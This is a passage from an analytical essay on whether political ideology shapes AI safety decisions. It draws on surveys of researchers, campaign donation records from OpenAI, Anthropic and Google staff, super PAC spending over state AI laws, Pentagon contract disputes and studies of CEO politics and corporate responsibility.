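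The two researchers had registered a prediction that people on the left would prefer government control more strongly than people on the right, but they found only a modest difference. Ideology was also a weak predictor of whether people put safety ahead of innovation, this time without holding perceived risk constant. By contrast, people who saw AI as risky preferred safety much more strongly.

#### Would the same be true of researchers?

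One reason for doubt is that Lundgren and Tallberg found differences by social position. They compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety-oriented proposals was 8.5 points smaller, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points larger. AI researchers resemble this group at least in their education. If people in this group weigh safety differently, they might also connect it with their politics differently.

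It's hard to say whether ideology shapes researchers' views on AI risk more or less than the public's. Researchers think about AI every day, so they have had more chances to fit it into a wider view of markets and the state, which would make ideology matter more. But they also have technical reasons for worrying or not worrying, which could make it matter less. Their careers are also at stake. A researcher might lose a year's work to a rule that delays the release of a model, while the same rule has little effect on a member of the public.

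Another difficulty is that combining results from seven countries could hide a link that exists in America but is absent or reversed in China or India. The American sample in the subjective experience survey did show such a link, with people on the right less supportive of regulation. That survey asked about AI with subjective experience and let people place themselves on the political scale, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the American result is a reason not to assume that ideology is irrelevant at companies based mainly in the United States.

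The outcomes also differ. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation in general and about AI at work, in policing and in war. They didn't ask people to choose between preventing biased answers and preventing human extinction, which is closer to the choice a company makes when it decides what its safety team should work on. Ideology could have almost no effect on support for regulation and still affect that choice, for instance if people on the left worried more about racial bias while people of all politics worried equally about extinction.

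### Why a group that mostly agrees reveals so little

If politics affects researchers' views on risk, a survey could easily miss the effect because so few researchers are on the right.

The statistics are fairly simple. When a regression estimates how much a person's view changes with each step along the political scale, the standard error of that estimate (its typical margin of error) is approximately

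σ / (s × √n)

where n is the number of people, s is the standard deviation of their positions on the scale (how spread out they are), and σ is how much their views vary for other reasons. From the published counts, s is about 2.0 for the researchers and 3.0 for the American public. To get an equally precise estimate, a survey would therefore need (3.0 / 2.0)² = 2.25 times as many researchers as members of the public. The 459 researchers provide about as much information on this as 204 ordinary Americans would. The 260 or so who saw each question on regulation provide as much as about 115.

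If politics and concern about AI had a correlation of 0.30 in the public, the correlation among researchers would also be smaller, at about 0.2, even if politics affected every individual in the same way. A reader who compared the two numbers might wrongly conclude that researchers were less ideological.

The link between politics and sympathy for business did show up among researchers, so an equally strong link between politics and views on regulation might well have shown up too, though a weaker one could have gone unnoticed.

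Most of the sample (360 of 459) sits between 2 and 6 on the scale, which is enough to suggest how a moderate left-winger differs from a centrist. But only six people chose 9 or 10, so any estimate for someone at 9 rests largely on the assumption that the same trend continues. A regression also gives extra weight to people far from the average, so a few unusual answers at the ends of the scale can shift the result. Recruiting more researchers in the same way would improve these estimates only slowly, because few of them would be on the firm right.

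The alignment survey had only four conservative respondents, so comparing them with the others is close to meaningless. If three of the four supported a pause, the rate among conservatives would be 75%. If one of those three changed their mind, it would be 50%.

Those four people are also unlikely to be typical conservatives. Most people who take up alignment research presumably do so because they think AI could be very dangerous, so conservatives and progressives in the field may agree about risk even if conservatives elsewhere in computer science worry much less. Comparing views within the field would therefore not reveal any effect that politics had on who joined it.

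If the researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are equally left-wing, their politics also can't be the reason that one company bans mass campaign emails and the other seems to allow them. A shared lean could still affect both companies, perhaps by leading them to test for racial bias, but comparing their researchers with each other wouldn't reveal that effect. Comparing them with an outside group, such as engineers in a more conservative industry, would help only if the groups were similar in other respects.

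A better survey would recruit extra right-leaning researchers. It would include separate questions on regulation, redistribution and speech, then have respondents divide a fixed safety budget between misuse, slanted or harmful speech, and loss of control. With 150 left-leaning and 150 right-leaning respondents, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 percentage points on a question that split them evenly, so the survey would probably detect a large effect of politics.

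## What do political donations from AI companies show?

Unlike surveys, donation records don't depend on people agreeing to take part. Public filings to the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) list the name, employer and donation amount of anyone who gives more than a small sum to a federal candidate. In the filings for 2025 and 2026, a donor's employer can be a misleading guide to their position. OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign to override state AI laws, and Anthropic helped fund the opposing side, but the OpenAI staff whose gifts attracted attention were mostly on Anthropic's side.

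### How the records work

A direct donation goes to a candidate's own campaign. The law caps it at $3,500 per election, so one person can give $7,000 across the primary and general elections. The FEC lists individual donors only once their gifts total $200, so the records miss many people who gave $50 or $100.

Donation records rely on donors to report their employers, and they contain mistakes. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes someone whose $17,500 in donations appeared under OpenAI, although they had left for Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI staff had given a little over $300,000 to campaigns by then, so this error equaled almost 6% of the total.

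Inconsistent names can also distort donor counts. Transformer's separate tracker of AI-related donations lists one Anthropic researcher both as "Daniel Ziegler", with $240,000 in gifts to a committee, and as "Ziegler Daniel", with another $550,000. A program that counted names would find two donors. The tracker's page for Google lists $14,000 from one person to one candidate. That is twice the legal maximum, so the filings may include the same gifts twice.

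Super PACs can take any sum from a person or a company and spend it on advertisements, as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. They must name their donors and report their spending. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, groups normally have 48 hours to report outside spending of at least $10,000. In the final 20 days of a race, the deadline shortens to 24 hours and the threshold falls to $1,000.

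Money that passes through a nonprofit is much harder to trace. As Koltai (2026) explains in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a "social welfare" organisation doesn't have to disclose its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit, but the original donors usually stay hidden. Spending can be hard to trace too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports, citing The Intercept, that one AI network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

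Federal records also leave out state elections. WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future, the larger of the two main AI networks, funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but FEC records would not show the full cost of that race.

### Who gave what

The largest personal gifts from anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna. Reports differ on how much each of them gave. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) says Brockman alone gave $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, analysed filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that the couple gave this $50 million between them, with Brockman himself giving $12.5 million to each group. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes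 regulation* (Rozen, 2026) also describes the $25 million for Leading the Future as a joint gift.

Some accounts say that Greg Brockman and his wife promised Leading the Future $50 million. But Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

But Leading the Future also has funders outside OpenAI. Koltai puts its funding at $125 million from the Brockmans, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. The Brockmans supplied about a fifth of that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave far less to politics. Mission Local found that he gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who introduced a bill to regulate AI.

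Anthropic, as a company, made two gifts totaling $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules. We know about the gifts because Anthropic announced them. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, but it says employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also given, so the staff totals below are probably too low.

These are the main gifts in the records that Mission Local and Transformer analysed:

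| Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First, a related super PAC | $1 million |
| Five other people at Anthropic | Public First | $2.2 million |
| Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic | Dream NYC, which backed Alex Bores | $790,000 |
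| OpenAI staff | Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance, which also backed Bores | $405,000 |
| One engineer at Google DeepMind | Public First | $250,000 |

Even among staff, a few people gave most of the money. Transformer's tracker lists $5.29 million in donations from people at Anthropic to AI-related campaigns and committees. Adding up the entries shows that six of them, including Amodei, gave at least $4.1 million of that, or 78%. Donations were even more concentrated at Google DeepMind. Its employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, according to Mission Local, but the figure would be about $70,000 without the engineer in the table. DeepMind's total is less certain because some of its employees may list their employer as Google.

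Direct donations are spread more widely because they are capped. Mission Local counted 45 Anthropic employees who gave a combined $254,000 to Alex Bores, a candidate in New York, and 34 who gave about $200,000 to Scott Wiener, a candidate in San Francisco. At OpenAI, 16 people gave $86,000 to Bores and 17 gave $93,000 to Wiener. By the end of March 2026, the median donor at Anthropic had given $6,500 to campaigns, but the average was above $12,500 because a few people had supported many candidates.

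Anthropic's staff also gave $360,074 to AnthroPAC, a committee that the company set up in April 2026 to support candidates of both parties. The committee's money comes from voluntary contributions by employees rather than from the company.

### The fight over state AI laws

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, as Stan (2026) explained in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First wants stronger safeguards. When Anthropic announced its first $20 million donation to Public First Action, it said the group opposed efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards".

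The two sides disagree less than their advertising budgets suggest. Both accept some rules for AI and want to protect children online. Even on state laws, the words "without adequate" leave open the possibility that Public First would accept a strict enough national law in place of state ones. Much of the dispute is therefore over how strict a national law must be before states lose the power to write their own.

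Bores and Wiener became important because both had written state laws of this kind. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety, transparency and reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models. Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, which would have made developers of very expensive models test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Wiener then led the effort to pass a milder law, SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Transformer describes the RAISE Act and SB 53 as models for several other states.

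Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, put the two networks' total spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything they spent in primaries.

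Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a clear rejection of AI rules. It's also hard to credit Leading the Future with his defeat, because the other side spent nearly twice as much. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), one critic said that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated the loss.

Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November, defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). He had a long record on other issues, so his win is weak evidence of what voters thought about SB 53.

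In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited by Stan. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives a similar figure: $250 million for the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and $170 million for cryptocurrency alone, which leaves $80 million for AI. The AI money was large for a single issue, but it was only about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* counts in House and Senate races.

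Much of the money went to candidates who lost. In the general election, the industry's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

### Is OpenAI for or against state AI rules?

Donations from Anthropic, its chief executive and its staff all lean in the same political direction. The leaning of OpenAI's donations depends on what we count, so OpenAI is a better test of method.

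Suppose we treat a gift to Leading the Future as a vote against state AI rules, and a gift to Bores, Wiener or a committee that backed Bores as a vote in favour. We leave out MAGA Inc., which supports a politician rather than an AI policy. We also count only people who work at OpenAI, so we include Brockman's own $12.5 million but not his wife's. Mission Local's figures then give the following:

| | Against state AI rules | For state AI rules |
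|---|---|---|
| Gifts | $12.5 million to Leading the Future | $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, $200,000 to Dream NYC, $86,000 to Bores and $93,000 to Wiener |
| Total | $12.5 million | $584,000 |
| Share of dollars | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| Number of donors | 1 | 17 to 36 |
| Share of donors | 3–6% | 94–97% |

The number of donors in favour is a range because some people probably gave to more than one of these recipients. There were 17 donors if everyone who gave to Bores or to a committee also gave to Wiener, and 36 if nobody gave to more than one recipient.

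OpenAI looks almost unanimously opposed to state AI rules when donations are measured in dollars, but almost unanimously in favour when donors are counted. A handful of small gifts to Leading the Future would hardly change the dollar result, but would weaken the donor result.

Dollars are the right measure for questions about influence on elections, because $8 million of hostile advertising has the same effect on a candidate no matter how many people paid for it. Matching Brockman's $12.5 million would take nearly 1,800 employees giving $7,000 each, and they would have to give to many candidates or committees for the money to have the same reach.

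Counting donors rather than dollars gives a better picture of which way politically active staff lean, because one rich person can't dominate the result. But it reveals little about other staff, since most of OpenAI's thousands of employees don't appear in these figures. Transformer found that many of OpenAI's largest donors seemed to work in areas related to AI safety, so they may well be more worried about AI than their colleagues.

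Neither measure is right for predicting what the company will do. Brockman's opinion probably carries more weight than that of one researcher in 36, though not 20 times as much as everyone else's combined. Even OpenAI's leaders didn't all give in the same direction, since Altman made a small donation to a senator who favours regulation. The company says that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

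Some of the 17 donors to Wiener might have given because they liked his record on housing or gay rights, not only because they support AI regulation. Without the Wiener donors, the count in favour falls to between 16 and 19 people, still against one. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on Wiener, but the example relies heavily on the Bores race.

### Party is a separate question

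It's tempting to translate all this into left and right, with Anthropic as the Democratic company and OpenAI as the Republican one. The two networks' own spending makes that difficult, because each has an arm for each party. Koltai followed the money through the filings in the last weeks before the election:

| Committee | Candidates it supports | What its network wants on AI | Money from its network |
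|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Democrats | Light, national rules | $20 million |
| American Mission | Republicans | Light, national rules | $20 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Democrats | Stronger safeguards | $19.4 million |
| Defending Our Values | Republicans | Stronger safeguards | $8.2 million |

Leading the Future divided its money evenly between Democrats and Republicans. About 70% of Public First's spending in the table went to Democrats, but it still spent millions on Republicans. A gift to either network is therefore good evidence of the donor's view of AI regulation, but it doesn't reliably show which party the donor supports.

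The tone of the advertisements on Trump varied with the audience. Leading the Future paid for a Think Big advertisement that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission advertisement that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also changed their tone to suit the audience. None of the advertisements Koltai compares mentioned AI.

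MAGA Inc., by contrast, spent $9.6 million supporting only Republicans in congressional races and $34.5 million attacking only Democrats, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*. So Brockman's gift to Leading the Future is about AI policy, while his gift of the same size to MAGA Inc. is about party, or at least Trump.

Methods that infer ideology from the parties people give to, such as the scores for corporate directors in the ProMarket analysis, can miss donors' views on AI policy. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at Anthropic until May 2026, gave $100,000 each to Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. On a scale that counts Democratic gifts as −1 and Republican gifts as +1, the two cancel out and Leike appears to have no strong opinion, even though both gifts went to supporters of stricter AI rules.

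Politicians don't divide neatly by party either. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won his June race for the Utah state Senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. The technology founders who answered the 2017 survey mostly voted for Democrats but disliked regulation, so a donor to Think Big would not have been unusual among them.

#### What share of Anthropic's donors are Democrats?

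The FEC doesn't publish a partisan share for any employer. Any percentage for "Anthropic donors" therefore comes from someone's own choice of which people and which recipients to include, and a figure that doesn't explain the choice isn't worth much. Transformer's tracker shows how much it matters. All of these results come from the same $5.29 million:

| What we count | Democratic share | Republican share |
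|---|---|---|
| Direct donations to candidates ($780,000) | 100% | 0% |
| Those donations plus committees that back one party ($1.78 million) | 94% | 6% |
| All the money in the tracker ($5.29 million) | 32% | 2% |

In the last row, the other 66% went to Public First and AnthroPAC, which support both parties or plan to. Someone could therefore report, with correct arithmetic, either that Anthropic's staff give only to Democrats or that less than a third of their money goes to Democrats.

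The tracker also covers only recipients with a connection to AI, so it would omit an employee's gift to a Republican senator because of taxes or abortion. The employees it lists gave to Democrats who had taken up AI safety, which partly reflects where such candidates were running. The figures exclude Anthropic's own $40 million as well, which is far more than its staff gave.

Anthropic employees who gave directly to AI-related candidates appear to have strongly favoured Democrats, but these records can't show how the whole workforce votes.

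### Do donors give from belief or to buy access?

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits. The Center, a watchdog on money in politics, argues that the donors, much like the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries before them, are buying political influence to get officials who will adopt the policies they prefer.

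That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out sincere belief. Someone who thought state laws would cripple American AI would spend money in much the same way to elect opponents of those laws. A desire for access is easier to distinguish, because a donor with that motive wants the goodwill of whoever holds office, whatever that person thinks.

The two motives should lead to somewhat different patterns of giving. Donors who give out of conviction have reason to support people who agree with them and to give where money could change the result. Donors who want access have reason to back likely winners and to stay on good terms with both parties.

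Leading the Future did some of each. It spent heavily to defeat a particular opponent, Bores. One observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said such spending was largely a message to other candidates, since a single new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. In the general election, though, the network spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. White describes the same tactic among cryptocurrency groups, which reward loyalty and improve their win record by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

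Some donations from Google executives look like relationship-building. Six people at the company, including its vice-president for government affairs, gave a total of $18,500 to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. One of the six, Kent Walker, also gave $3,500 to Haley Stevens, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. Google deals with Congress on many issues and would benefit from knowing both politicians, though Walker may also admire them.

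The case that donors were seeking access is strongest for gifts to MAGA Inc. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) found that it repeatedly received large gifts from people and companies that wanted favourable treatment from the Trump administration or had recently received it. Trump can't run for president again, and MAGA Inc. had raised $449 million by mid-October but reported spending only $44 million for and against congressional candidates. Giving to it was therefore an inefficient way to influence the midterms, but a good way to please the president.

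None of this shows that Brockman wanted a favour. He may support Trump, or think the administration's approach to AI is good for the country.

His gift to Leading the Future can also be read in more than one way. Rozen points out that Brockman has called for AI safeguards and signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement, which commits companies to working with independent auditors, while the group he funds opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI. This could be hypocrisy, but a person can consistently want one set of federal rules and dislike fifty sets of state ones. Brockman told staff that he wouldn't give the second $25 million because the matter had become "so much of a distraction". He might have stopped for that reason whether he gave out of belief or to gain access.

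Belief explains most of the gifts from staff better than self-interest does. A person can't buy much access with $7,000, and a researcher has little use for access anyway. The OpenAI staff who backed Bores were also opposing a network that their company's president funded, and they could lose money on any shares they held if strict rules made the company less valuable. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that such people are freer to disagree with their employers because their talent is hard to replace.

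Some donors have explained why they gave. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, said he gave partly because no law requires AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. Transformer also suggests that many donors were influenced by effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give money where they think it will do the most good. Transformer isn't neutral here, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose employees gave to some of the same candidates.

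That influence makes the donor counts weaker evidence than they seem. Posts on LessWrong, the forum where AE Studio found most of its alignment researchers, urged readers to support particular candidates, including Bores and Wiener. If 45 people at Anthropic gave to Bores after reading the same few arguments, they didn't make 45 independent judgments, though they may all have been sincere.

Anthropic's corporate gifts are harder to judge. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, which fits with the personal donations Amodei and his staff made. But a company that already runs extensive safety tests might also gain from a law that forces competitors to do the same.

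Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from using its money on elections. This makes the gift look less like an attempt to buy politicians, but the condition is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic's money for educating the public could free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs. The nonprofit keeps its donor list private, so outsiders can't check who paid for what.

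A donation that goes against an AI leader's own interests is better evidence of what they believe than a far larger one that might win favour with the government. By that standard, a few thousand dollars from an OpenAI researcher to Bores is fairly good evidence of the researcher's view on AI rules. Brockman's millions to MAGA Inc. are poor evidence of what he thinks a chatbot should say about race or immigration.

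## How could political beliefs reach a company's safety decisions?

A political belief affects a company's safety decisions only if someone who holds it can change what the company does. A chief executive can make those decisions directly. A company can also attract staff who think alike, employees can threaten to leave, and the people who write a model's instructions can put their own values into them. Studies of other industries suggest that this kind of political influence is real but usually small.

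### When the leader decides

In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. That year Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human decision. In February 2025 he co-wrote the post announcing new principles, which contained neither ban. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the change and its consequences.

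Hassabis gave a political reason for dropping the bans, which was that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out. Someone who believes this could sincerely conclude that refusing military work makes the world less safe. But Hassabis doesn't have the final say at Google. When he tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Google also had government contracts and antitrust cases to consider, so it might have dropped the bans whatever Hassabis believed.

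Dario Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of belief because his decision was expensive. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its models. Amodei refused to drop Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and, as Fortune (2026) reported, ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. A leader who cared only about revenue would probably have given in, though a principled stand can also attract customers and staff.

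It's less clear which political belief was involved. Civil libertarians on the left oppose domestic surveillance, and so do people on the right who distrust the state. OpenAI, which accepted a Pentagon deal, named almost the same limits as Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes its red lines as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". The two companies differed mainly over what contract would protect those limits, and knowing where their leaders fall on a left-right scale would do little to predict that difference.

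### Who joins and who leaves

In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's lead safety researchers, resigned and joined Anthropic. He said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, that nearly half the staff focused on long-term risks had left within several months. Anthropic began after similar departures. Mission Local counts seven employees who left OpenAI over safety before Anthropic was founded in 2021.

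Moves like these can make two companies' staff more different even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose each company has 100 safety researchers, 50 of whom are very worried about extinction. If 20 of the worried ones move from the first company to the second, the worried share falls to 30 out of 80 (38%) at the first and rises to 70 out of 120 (58%) at the second. If they moved because the second company was already more careful, an outsider might wrongly conclude that worried staff had made it careful.

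This sorting seems to depend more on views about safety than on party, since politically active staff at OpenAI and Anthropic gave to many of the same candidates. Some sorting also seems to happen before anyone applies for a job, judging by the market-friendly answers Stanford's computer science students gave.

American employers in general differ a lot by party. The management scholar Donald Hambrick told Penn State that it makes more sense to speak of red and blue companies than of red and blue states. Hudson (2025) studied 823 American firms over 21 years and found that executives drifted towards the politics of their chief executive, but found only weak evidence that firms selected executives for their ideology. If this also happens at AI companies, managers who share their leader's politics may not have shared them when they joined.

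### Staff pressure and resignation

Alex Turner's campaign inside Google began with an openly political aim. After Homeland Security officers killed two people in January 2026, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he also tried to stop Google from accepting a similar deal.

Turner judged that Google could ignore 100 ordinary engineers but not a few people it couldn't replace. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and got about 250 colleagues to sign a petition asking Dean to act. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for a body that would review contracts and could delay a deal by at most 10 days. If management overruled the body, all AI employees would learn of it in a yearly report. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but they never gave Turner an evaluation. More than 600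 employees then signed a letter to Pichai.

Google signed the contract in April anyway. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, it bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful uses. Turner, who resigned, argues that the restrictions aren't binding.

The pressure may still have had some effect. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief made some officials worry that Google might back out of a deal. Google had dropped a military contract before, in 2018, after staff protests. But by April 2026 OpenAI had already signed, so Google would have lost business by refusing, without keeping AI out of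 the Pentagon.

Other people left over the same kind of work for different reasons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, accepted that AI has a role in national security but thought the company had announced its deal before defining the safeguards. Business Today (2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, a director at Google, told colleagues he was a pacifist. OpenAI could have kept Kalinowski by negotiating more slowly, but Google probably could not have kept Mayrhofer that way.

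Resignations over catastrophic risk are harder to connect with politics. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He also thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone, which is partly a view about regulation. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and stayed. Hubinger's personal estimate is that there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). They seem to disagree more about whether working at a leading company helps than about politics.

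David Robinson quit OpenAI soon after writing the safety reports for 12 of its launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he objected to a culture of rushing from launch to launch, when he thought the work needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. A socialist or a conservative could make Robinson's complaint. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February because she objected to advertising in ChatGPT, given how much users confide in it.

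OpenAI staff had more success on a directly political matter. In May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about its relationship with Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Greg Brockman funded. Soon afterwards, OpenAI said publicly that no outside political group speaks for it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. This protest may have worked because making a statement costs a company much less money than giving up a military contract.

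*CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure* (2014) reports strong evidence that a chief executive's liberalism affects how likely activism is. Employees may stay silent because they agree with their leader or because they expect to be ignored, so we should be careful about interpreting their silence as contentment.

### The documents that instruct a model

Companies get a model to follow written rules mainly by rewarding compliant answers in training and by adding instructions to each conversation. If a rule requires a model to present both sides of "contested" questions, somebody must still decide whether the causes of climate change are contested, or only the policies for dealing with it. Two drafters could agree on the rule's wording but interpret it differently, and so produce models that give different answers.

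One person's politics probably matter less in a document written by many people, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, than in a short set of instructions that a few people can edit, such as the ones xAI gives Grok.

Customers can also change a company's safety rules. In a post that Fortune quoted, Turner said that Google had committed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. If so, the beliefs of officials in Washington could change what Google's models refuse to do for the military without anyone at Google changing their mind.

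### What happens in other industries

There are too few AI companies for a good statistical study of these channels, but management scholars have studied thousands of ordinary firms. They usually look at corporate social responsibility (CSR), which is what a company does, beyond what the law requires, to benefit people other than its owners.

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, scored 249 chief executives from 0 (conservative) to 1 (liberal) by their political donations in the ten years before they took the job. The score averages the Democratic share of a person's donations, dollars, years of giving and recipients. For example, someone might give $1,000 to a different Democrat in each of three years, then $9,000 to a Republican committee in a fourth. The Democratic share is 0.25 for dollars and 0.75 for each of the other three measures, so the score is 0.63.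 One large cheque therefore can't dominate the result the way Brockman's did when we counted OpenAI's donations in dollars.

Companies with liberal chief executives made greater advances in corporate social responsibility (CSR), especially when those executives had more power. Conservative executives' CSR efforts depended more on recent profits. In a summary for Social Science Space (2013), the three researchers called conservative executives "fair weather supporters" of CSR.

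*Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to go Green?* (Di Giuli and Kostovetsky, 2012) is more useful for estimating the size of the effect. It covers the 3,000 largest listed American companies from 2003 to 2009. A ratings firm tracked 56 good and bad practices, and each company's corporate social responsibility score was its number of good practices minus its number of bad ones. Companies whose chief executives had given only to Democrats scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than companies whose chief executives had given only to Republicans, after adjustments for industry, state and other traits.

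A gap of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups of companies is small. A random company from the higher group scores higher than a random one from the lower group only about 54% of the time. The politics of the surrounding state mattered almost as much, as a 10-point rise in its Democratic vote went with an increase of 0.11.

The two economists also tested whether politics and CSR are linked only because responsible companies attract Democrats. They used the voting pattern of the state where a company's founder went to college, which the company's later behaviour can't have caused. The link remained. This is decent evidence that politics influences companies, but it isn't conclusive, because a college can shape a founder in other ways too.

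A chief executive's party appears to explain only a small part of their influence on CSR. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) estimated that differences between chief executives account for about 30% of the variation in CSR. If half of all companies had Democratic leaders and half had Republican ones, a gap of 0.15 standard deviations between the two groups would account for about 0.6%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different methods, and Wernicke and colleagues' method produces larger estimates of chief executives' influence than older methods do.

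Employees' politics may matter separately from the chief executive's. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017), in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, matched political donors to their employers at Fortune 500 companies from 1998 to 2012 and averaged the donors' politics. Companies with more liberal workforces tended to have higher corporate social responsibility (CSR) ratings, more women in top management and health cover for same-sex partners, even after accounting for the chief executive's ideology. The researchers wrote for LSE that the link with CSR was stronger in companies that depend on skilled people, because these companies leave more decisions to employees.

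Later work has complicated these results:

- Some studies found no link between a chief executive's politics and CSR. However, Ozgen, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, combined 420 studies and found that liberal chief executives went with more responsible behaviour and less irresponsible behaviour.
- The effect depends on who is president. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) covers 751 chief executives, and Becker's Hospital Review's *How the White House affects corporate social responsibility* reports that liberals' efforts fell by 18% when their side held the White House.
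- The chief executive may not be the most important person to study. An analysis of 318 samples, described by UNLV, found that the characteristics of boards had a stronger relationship with CSR than those of executives.

#### Do these firms resemble AI laboratories?

In some ways the effect could be larger at an AI company. Founders run several of the leading AI companies, and Chin and colleagues found that powerful chief executives had more influence. AI companies also depend on researchers who are hard to replace, and Gupta and colleagues found a stronger effect where companies depended on staff like that.

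But corporate social responsibility (CSR) is a poor stand-in for AI safety. CSR ratings cover matters such as diversity and the environment, on which the two parties openly disagree, but not misalignment, on which they have no settled positions. Donations to a party are also a weak guide to views on AI policy, as the AI super PACs showed. And even if the same small effect existed, five companies would be too few to detect it, since reliably detecting a gap of 0.15 standard deviations would take about 700 companies on each side.

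### What each belief predicts

With so few companies, it helps to state in advance what each belief should change and what it should leave alone.

| Belief | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate business less | Leaders prefer voluntary commitments to binding laws, but don't necessarily do less safety work | Leaders who hold this belief support strict laws as often as other leaders do |
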